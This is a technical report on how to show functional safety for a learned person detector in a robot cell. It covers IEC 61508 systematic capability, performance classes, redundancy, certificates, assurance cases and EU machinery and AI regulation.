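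The route is also meant for reusing existing elements. A team that trains its own new detector isn't reusing anything, and an assessor may well ask why the team didn't follow the standard from the start.

Operating experience can still support an assessment that rests mainly on other evidence. The 61508 Association recommends confidence-in-use arguments wherever possible at SIL 3. It also quotes the informal three-level scale of rigour in Annex C of IEC 61508-3, which suggests the lowest level for SIL 1 and SIL 2. Examples at that level are field trials and black-box testing based on judgement. The robot-cell team can cite this scale when an assessor asks why so much of its evidence comes from sampling, but the scale is informative and doesn't remove the requirement for a review.

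### Performance classes from IEC TS 62998-1

Morikawa and Matsubara also propose judging the model's output by a measured probability. They take their criterion from IEC TS 62998-1, whose performance classes for sensors run from A to F. The probability $P$ of a safe output must satisfy:

$$P>1-\frac{L}{D}$$

Here $L$ is the permitted number of dangerous failures per hour and $D$ is the number of demands per hour. A detector that receives $D$ demands an hour and fails on a share $1-P$ of them has $D(1-P)$ dangerous failures an hour, which must be less than $L$. With $L=10^{-6}$ and $D=4$, $P$ must exceed $1-2.5\times10^{-7}$, which means less than one failure in 4 million demands.

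Morikawa and Matsubara reproduce the specification's minimum probabilities for each class but not the demand rates on which those probabilities are based. The last column below is calculated from their figures and the upper limit of each level's failure-rate band.

| Class | Level | $L$ per hour | Permitted share of failures | Demand rate this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | PL a | 10⁻⁴ | 2.4 × 10⁻³ | Once a day |
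| B | PL b | 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | Once an hour |
| C | PL c, SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.0 × 10⁻⁶ | Once an hour |
| D | PL d, SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ | Four times an hour |
| E | PL e, SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ | Four times an hour |
| F | SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | Four times an hour |

The demand rates come out as round figures for all six classes, so the formula fits the values. *Ensuring the Safe Detection of Persons w/ 2D LiDAR* (Nehrkorn and Glieden, 2019), a presentation from the sensor manufacturer SICK, gives the same correspondence between classes and levels. Its example class B sensor has the same bound, at one demand per hour.

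IEC calls these values the minimum "coverage probability/decision probability" in the specification's list of tables. Coverage probability applies to a measurement, such as a distance, and is the share of cases in which the true value lies within the stated uncertainty. Decision probability applies to an answer such as "person" or "empty", which is what the robot cell needs. Morikawa and Matsubara illustrate their proposal with a distance measurement whose errors follow a normal distribution. Class D would then require an allowance for error of about 5.2 standard deviations in each direction.

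The proposal is weakest here. A few hundred measurements are enough to estimate a standard deviation, but engineers would be relying on the normal curve for events far rarer than any they had observed. A network that fails to detect a person reports the distance to the wall behind them, rather than a slightly wrong distance to the person. If the network gives a yes-or-no answer instead, there is no such curve to extrapolate from, so the team would have to count misses.

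Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 4 million takes about 12 million entries without a miss, which the 500 cells would need a century to record. The class D figure is also about 33 times stricter than the robot cell's own limit, because it is based on four demands an hour, whereas people enter this cell only about ten times a week. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction: Why You Will Never Have Enough Images* (2024) argues that developers have to compare a classifier's performance with real safety targets. For example, a classifier that fails once in 10⁸ images is still unusable in a car that can tolerate only one failure in 10⁹.

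### Performance classes and systematic capability

Even if the team could collect 12 million entries, the detector would not have SC 2 as a result. IEC copies the definition of systematic capability from IEC 61508-4 into TS 62998-1, with a note that developers determine it by reference to the requirements for avoiding and controlling systematic faults, and a measured probability isn't one of those requirements. Morikawa and Matsubara agree in effect, since in their overview they credit this method with assuring reliable output but mark the entry for a reliable process as not applicable.

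The specification is still relevant to systematic capability. IEC wrote it because the general standards give too little guidance on whether a sensor can detect its object in rain, dust or poor light, and it counts this ability among a sensor's systematic capabilities. IEC's *Varnost strojev* (2026), the Slovenian edition of a draft that would turn the specification into a full standard, describes detection capability as part of systematic capability. Meeting class D would therefore be good evidence for one part of the claim. The team would still need evidence about development, and SICK's engineers likewise say the examination should follow the functional safety standards.

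Voting on the draft closed on 1 May 2026. The draft's list of changes includes a "practical use" option in the clause on choosing the required performance class. The option's name is easily confused with "proven in use", which the draft excludes from its scope, as the 2019 specification does.

### Two elements with one level more

Microchip's *Rationale*, the chip manufacturer's page on functional safety, summarises how IEC 61508-2 allows developers to combine two sufficiently independent elements with systematic capability (SC) N and claim at most SC N+1, where N is 1, 2 or 3. Developers may use an element in this way only once, so they can't reach SC 3 by adding more SC 1 elements.

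The process industry's standard has a parallel clause, which Ricque (2013) quotes in *HFT and systematic capability in IEC 61508 and IEC 61511*. It applies where a systematic fault in one device causes a failure "only in combination with a second systematic fault of another device". The developers of the robot cell could therefore reach SC 2 with two SC 1 detectors, if each could detect the person on its own and the robot stopped when either did.

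N is at least 1, so two networks with no systematic capability don't combine to give SC 1. The rule lowers the level that the team must establish for each learned model, but it doesn't give the team a way to establish any level.

### Two separately trained networks

Combined channels also need to be independent. Two networks that share a camera both lose their input if something covers the lens, and two networks trained on the same images have the same gaps in their training data. TR 5469 suggests using different teams, labelling rules, training data, hardware and sensors. It describes separately trained models as unlikely to be wrong on the same test cases, but gives no measurements.

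Results from D'Amour and colleagues' ResNet-50 models set a minimum on how often two of those models are wrong together. Each model was wrong on about 24.1% of ordinary images. If their errors were independent, two models would both be wrong on 0.241², or 5.8%. But two models gave different answers on only 16% of the images. They always differ when one is right and the other wrong, so each can be wrong alone on at most 8%. Both must then be wrong on at least 16.1% of the images, nearly three times the figure for independent errors. When one model was wrong, the other was also wrong at least two-thirds of the time.

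These models differed only in their random seeds. Some of the shared errors are probably ambiguous or mislabelled images that no model could get right. Networks from different teams should share fewer errors, but the team using them would have to measure how many they share.

If two person detectors each miss one entry in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person once in a million entries, which is within the limit of one in 120,000. If the second detector misses two thirds of the people the first one misses, the pair fails once in 1,500 entries, only slightly better than one detector alone. To meet the limit, the second may miss no more than about one in 120 of the people the first misses.

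Showing this would take about 360 such people, all found by the second detector. Since the first detector misses only one entry in 1,000, the team would need 360,000 entries to collect them. Testing the pair directly takes the same number, so a second network saves no testing unless someone assumes that the two detectors fail independently.

TR 5469 suggests demonstrating through simulation that redundant networks have no common cause failures. Simulation can produce 360,000 entries quickly and is well worth using to find cases that both networks miss. It can't show that no such cases exist in the factory, because both networks might fail on something the simulator doesn't render, such as oil stains on overalls.

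Morikawa and Matsubara go further and propose three or more redundant networks. They rely on the idea in ISO 26262 that three or more simultaneous, independent hardware faults need no safety measures. They concede that making wrong predictions as rare as hardware faults is an open technical problem, and that each network may still need measures against systematic failures at the original level. This approach comes last in their comparison of five approaches by cost and difficulty.

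### A network beside a conventional sensor

A network and a laser scanner have much less in common than two networks do. Dark overalls against a dark floor may hide a person from a camera, while the scanner measures distance with its own light. If the scanner already has SC 1, the developer would only need to establish SC 1 for the network.

The rule applies only to people whom both devices can detect. If a technician kneels behind the robot's base, outside the scanner's flat beam, a fault in the network can cause a failure by itself, so the condition about a second fault isn't met. For that technician, the pair has only the network's capability.

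IEC (2020) gives a worked example of a small robot that carries mail around a university campus. The robot combines two laser scanners with a time-of-flight camera, which measures distance at every pixel. The required level is PL b, and each of the three sensors is suitable for PL b on its own. Combining them widens the area the robot can monitor but doesn't raise the level achieved. A camera added to cover a scanner's blind spot also only widens the monitored area, so it has to reach the required level by itself in that spot.

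An overhead depth camera with conventional software would be a better second channel for the robot cell. It could signal whenever something rises at least 20 cm above the known shape of the floor and fixtures, and it would see the kneeling technician from the same side as the network does. The designer would still have to decide how to combine the two signals.

| Rule for stopping | The network misses a person | Someone leaves a box on the floor |
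|---|---|---|
| Stop if either device signals | The depth camera stops the robot | The robot stops |
| Stop only if both signal | **The robot keeps moving** | The robot keeps moving |

Only the first rule provides redundancy. Under the second, a fault in either device defeats the safety function, so the combination is worse than the weaker device alone. But under the first rule, the robot also stops for boxes. If it must keep running past them, the builder still depends on the network's own systematic capability.

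## Judging a claim of systematic capability

Whichever way the robot-cell team supports its claim, someone outside the team has to decide whether to believe it. An assessor can examine the evidence directly, but a buyer usually gets only a certificate and a safety manual and has to work out from them what the assessor accepted.

### The functional safety assessment

In IEC 61508, a functional safety assessment is an independent, evidence-based judgement of whether a system is as safe as it needs to be. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the term more broadly, to cover eight steps from hazard analysis to certification.

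IEC 61508 calls for more independence at higher levels, as this table from the 61508 Association's guide shows.

| Assessor | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent person | Highly recommended | Highly recommended for simple, familiar designs | Not recommended | Not recommended |
| Independent department | No recommendation | Highly recommended for complex or novel designs | Highly recommended for simple, familiar designs | Not recommended |
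| Independent organisation | No recommendation | No recommendation | Highly recommended for complex or novel designs | Highly recommended |

For the robot cell, this points to an independent department, as in the review of the training choices. A small company may have to hire an outside firm, while a large one may have a group whose management and resources are separate enough for it to count as an independent organisation.

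The 61508 Association's guide divides Part 3 of IEC 61508 into targets of evaluation, each linked to one or more clauses. For each target, it gives the objective, comments, advice on meeting it and the evidence an assessor must check. The aim is a shared interpretation that doesn't depend on one assessor's preferences.

The targets were written for devices such as pressure transmitters, so an assessor has to adapt them for a learned model. The following example shows how an assessor could do this for the robot cell.

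| Clause of Part 3 | Evidence to ask for | Finding that should hold up the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 6, software management | A version list that includes images, labels and weights | The weights on the device don't match the checksum in the test report |
| 7.2, safety requirements | The twelve-clause specification and its change history | The team relaxed the miss limit after seeing the results |
| 7.4, design and development | The training log, tool evidence and reasons for omitted techniques | The team left out module tests of the model without giving a reason |
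| 7.7, validation | Entries into the finished cell, listed by condition | Only an overall average is available |
| 7.8, modification | The impact analysis for each retraining | Test results from the old weights support the new ones |
| 7.9, verification | Results on sealed images | The team had used the same images to choose the model |

An assessor should also watch the detector at work, preferably with people and clothes the developers never used. This can expose a serious fault, but it can't confirm that the detector stays within the permitted miss rate. If 50 entries produce no misses, the assessor can be 95% confident only that the detector misses fewer than about 6% of entries.

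The 61508 Association notes that inspectors from Britain's Health and Safety Executive need not accept a favourable assessment as sufficient evidence that software is safe, even though the Executive took part in meetings on the guide.

### The safety manual

By definition, a systematic capability holds only if the user follows the safety manual, so a vague manual makes the claim vague. For example, people interpret "normal factory lighting" differently, so a manual is clearer if it specifies 200 to 2,000 lux at floor level, which a technician can measure.

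The manual for a learned detector needs several conditions that a light curtain's manual could leave out:

- the people, postures and clothing that the tests covered
- the camera type, lens and mounting height
- the greatest number of entries per week
- the version and checksum of the model
- the conditions in which testers found misses.

The number of entries matters because the team calculated its limit of one miss in 120,000 from ten entries a week. With 50 entries a week, the same detector could cause 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is outside the PL d band.

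The user also has to keep the cell within the operating domain. The National Academies warn that a learned model used to check this will make errors of its own. An ordinary light sensor can stop the robot when the floor is too dark. No simple sensor can recognise an untested jacket, so the manual has to require a site rule, such as approved work clothes for everyone who enters. That rule protects visitors only if someone notices when they are wearing something else, such as a raincoat.

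### Reading a certificate

The first thing to check on a certificate is what the assessor examined. A certificate for a chip covers the computing hardware but not the customer's programs. A process certificate, like Dongfeng's from TÜV Rheinland, doesn't cover any particular detector.

The next table shows extracts from two invented certificates that a supplier might offer for the robot cell.

| | Certificate 1 | Certificate 2 |
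|---|---|---|
| Item | Complete detector: camera, computer, inference software 4.2 and model 7, with its checksum | Inference software 4.2 |
| Standard | IEC 61508, Parts 1 to 3, 2010 edition | IEC 61508-3, 2010 edition |
| Safety function | Signal within 0.3 s that a person is inside the marked floor area | Calculate a network's output within a stated error and time |
| Systematic capability | SC 2 | **SC 3** |
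| Dangerous hardware failures | 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour | Not applicable |
| Conditions | Safety manual 2.1: camera 5 m above the floor, 200 to 2,000 lux, listed clothing, at most ten entries a week | Safety manual 4.0: listed processors; the user must show that the model is suitable |
| Departures from recommended techniques | Image tests replace a walk-through of the weights; reasons in the assessment report | None |

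Certificate 2 has the higher level, but it supports only the claim that the software calculates correctly. If the software correctly calculates a score of 0.1 for a kneeling technician, it has performed its certified function, even though the robot keeps moving. A supplier who advertised "SC 3 person detection" on this basis would be claiming something the assessor never examined. The certificate is still useful to a detector manufacturer, who can build on the software without having it assessed again.

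Certificate 1 supports SC 2 for person detection, provided the buyer's cell matches the manual. If the buyer mounts the camera at 6 m with the same lens, each pixel covers 1.44 times as much floor, so a person lying there takes up 31% fewer pixels. The detector may still work, but the certificate no longer supports the claim. It also wouldn't cover model 8 after a retraining.

The buyer also has to account for the rest of the safety function. If the buyer reserves half of the limit of 10⁻⁶ failures per hour for misses by the network and subtracts the failure rate of the detector's hardware, 3 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour remain for the safety controller and the device that cuts power to the drives.

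A certificate to the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 doesn't show that the detector meets the third edition, which may also require class II software to satisfy TS 22440.

Finally, the buyer should ask for the assessment report, because the reasons for the departures are the most disputed part of Certificate 1.

### Assurance cases

Many proposals put such reasons in an assurance case, also called a safety case. *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues, 2026) describes an assurance case as claims about the system, evidence, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claims. Developers start with the claim that the system is acceptably safe and divide it into narrower claims until evidence can settle each one.

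TR 5469 calls for developers to combine the acceptance criteria for their chosen methods into an overall argument, which they can present in an assurance case. Under clause 7.3 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, the argument must also show that the criteria fit a risk-acceptance principle that applies to any technology. One such principle is ALARP, under which developers reduce a risk until it is as low as reasonably practicable. Another is GAMAB, under which a new system must be at least as safe overall as the one it replaces. If the detector replaced a locked gate, for example, it would have to be at least as safe overall as the gate.

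Part of the robot cell's assurance case could look like this, again with invented results.

| Claim | Evidence | Acceptance criterion | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The camera can see enough of anyone on the floor | Cylinder tests across the floor | At least 0.02 m² visible at every point | Yes |
| The detector misses at most one entry in 120,000 overall | 360,000 entries without a miss | 95% confidence | Yes |
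| The same limit holds for people kneeling in dark overalls | 3,600 of those entries, also without a miss | 95% confidence | **No** |

The 3,600 entries are only enough to support a limit of about one miss in 1,200, which is a hundred times weaker than the limit claimed. The team could collect more entries, paint the floor a lighter colour or ban dark overalls from the cell. The last two are cheap, so under ALARP the team would struggle to justify doing nothing.

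Locherer and colleagues also want developers to monitor the claims after delivery. In their example, an indicator reports a problem when a person detector misses someone in more than a set number of successive images, such as five. If the robot cell's camera takes 20 images a second, five misses use up 0.25 s of the permitted 0.3 s. The indicator needs an independent record of entries, such as the one from the door switch.

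### Whether an argument can replace prescribed techniques

Engineers disagree about whether an assurance case can satisfy a standard that prescribes techniques. In *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), Britain's Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET) sees a gap between the methods used to build AI and those that safety standards recommend. It wants developers to close the gap with "alternative safety arguments", and proposes ten pillars for an assurance case, including data, security, human factors and maintenance. The IET still expects developers to justify their use of AI against the requirements and principles of standards such as IEC 61508, even if they use other techniques to meet them.

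The National Academies likewise doubt that code analysis and requirements tracing are enough for learned components, and expect runtime monitoring and estimates of a model's uncertainty to become more important. They list safety cases alongside software testing as a verification and validation technique, so a safety case would add to the tests without replacing them. They also conclude that learned vision systems will never be perfect and that system design must allow for this. That counts against the robot cell's design, which relies on a single network to detect everyone.

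A sceptical assessor can reply that conformity with IEC 61508 means meeting its requirements. If an argument could replace any of them, two teams with the same evidence might get different assessment results because one argued more persuasively.

This objection is right about requirements but too strict about techniques, since developers may depart from most of them if they give reasons. The 61508 Association accepts alternatives that "meet the spirit" of the standard, as long as the assessor checks that they suit the target and the SIL. The robot-cell team can therefore argue that tests on sealed images replace a walk-through of the weights, which is only recommended at SIL 2. But Part 3 also requires developers to verify the software against its specification. The team can't use an assurance case to avoid this requirement or to justify the claim about kneeling people, for which the evidence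 is too weak.

Locherer and colleagues hope that a good assurance case will let an assessor judge a system without cumbersome whole-system tests. This seems optimistic for a person detector, since most of the evidence comes from tests. They also report that notified bodies accept no concrete, systematic approach to assessing AI. Notified bodies are organisations that European governments authorise to assess products, and the robot-cell team will probably need one.

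### The Machinery Regulation

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, known as the Machinery Regulation, will replace the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. Products that follow harmonised European standards are legally presumed to meet the safety requirements those standards cover, but manufacturers may instead show in their technical file that a product complies. They can therefore rely more on an assurance case under the Regulation than under IEC 61508.

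Some products need third-party assessment whatever standards the manufacturer follows. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories, one of which is safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". Locherer and colleagues describe three procedures for products of this kind:

- **Type-examination.** A notified body examines a sample and its documents, and the manufacturer ensures that later units match it.
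- **Full quality assurance.** A notified body assesses the manufacturer's quality management system.
- **Unit verification.** A notified body examines the individual product.

Type-examination would suit a company that sells many identical detectors. Unit verification would suit a factory that builds one for its own use, since that factory also counts as a manufacturer under the Regulation.

A builder who buys a detector that has already passed third-party assessment doesn't need a third party to certify the machine again just because it contains the detector. When the learned system is built into the machine, the notified body assesses only that system, according to the European Co-ordination of Notified Bodies for Machinery's *Horizontal Recommendation for Use Sheets (RfUs)* (2026). Type-examination certificates last up to five years from the date of issue, but manufacturers can't use them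 before 20 January 2027.

Under the Regulation, the manufacturer's risk assessment should cover the software updates it foresees, which is another reason to plan the yearly retraining. If a factory retrains the detector on its own initiative, and this creates a hazard or increases a risk so much that the machine needs significant new protective measures, the factory must carry out a new conformity assessment.

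### Whether a frozen model is "self-evolving"

The Regulation doesn't define "self-evolving behaviour", and the robot cell's weights stay fixed after training. Recital 55 excludes software "incapable of learning or evolving" that developers programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. The network can't learn during use, which is a good reason to exclude it. But nobody programmed how it recognises people, and even with fixed weights it remains opaque and dependent on data, which are two of the reasons recital 54 gives for third-party assessment.

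Intertek (2025), a testing company, concludes that frozen models generally count. It sells AI assurance services, so it benefits from a broad reading, but its argument is close to recital 54.

The European Commission has not settled the question. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* reports that on 5 November 2026 the Commission's expert group endorsed four chapters of official guidance, none of them about AI safety functions. The editors had not yet fully approved the draft on that subject. The guidance won't be legally binding.

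The robot cell's person detector may need third-party assessment even if its frozen model isn't self-evolving. Part B of the Regulation's Annex I lists protective devices designed to detect people, and their manufacturers can avoid third-party assessment only by following harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French organisation that follows European work on occupational risks, notes that no such standards on AI are available yet. The robot-cell team should therefore plan for a notified body and contact one early, because Locherer and colleagues cite a warning that too few may be qualified to assess AI.

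### The AI Act after July 2026

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Originally, a learned safety component in a machine would have had to meet both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this on 27 July 2026. Only a few articles of the AI Act now apply directly to AI in machinery, including the rule for classifying systems as high-risk.

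The Commission must instead add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's provisions, such as those on risk management, data, quality management and monitoring after sale. Until machinery standards for AI exist, manufacturers can use harmonised standards under the AI Act to show that they meet the requirements.

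The dispute about frozen models also affects these rules. The *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) link high-risk status to a system's relevance to safety and to whether the law requires third-party assessment. If a frozen detector doesn't need such an assessment, the 2028 requirements may not apply to it.

Moving the requirements was controversial. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, says the change was presented at short notice and had long been contentious. *AI Omnibus deal*, by the digital rights network EDRi, treats it as part of a rollback of safeguards. EUROGIP thinks the aim is to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but adds that the effect depends on what the Commission writes. The Omnibus requires a level of protection consistent with the AI Act,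 so the critics may be wrong, but nobody can check this until the new requirements exist.

Some current guidance is out of date because it relies on Article 43 of the AI Act, which no longer applies directly to machinery. Examples are the notified bodies' sheet on who may assess AI and the approval procedure that Locherer and colleagues describe. A buyer who is offered a robot-cell detector with an "AI Act certificate" should ask which legal requirement the certificate covers.
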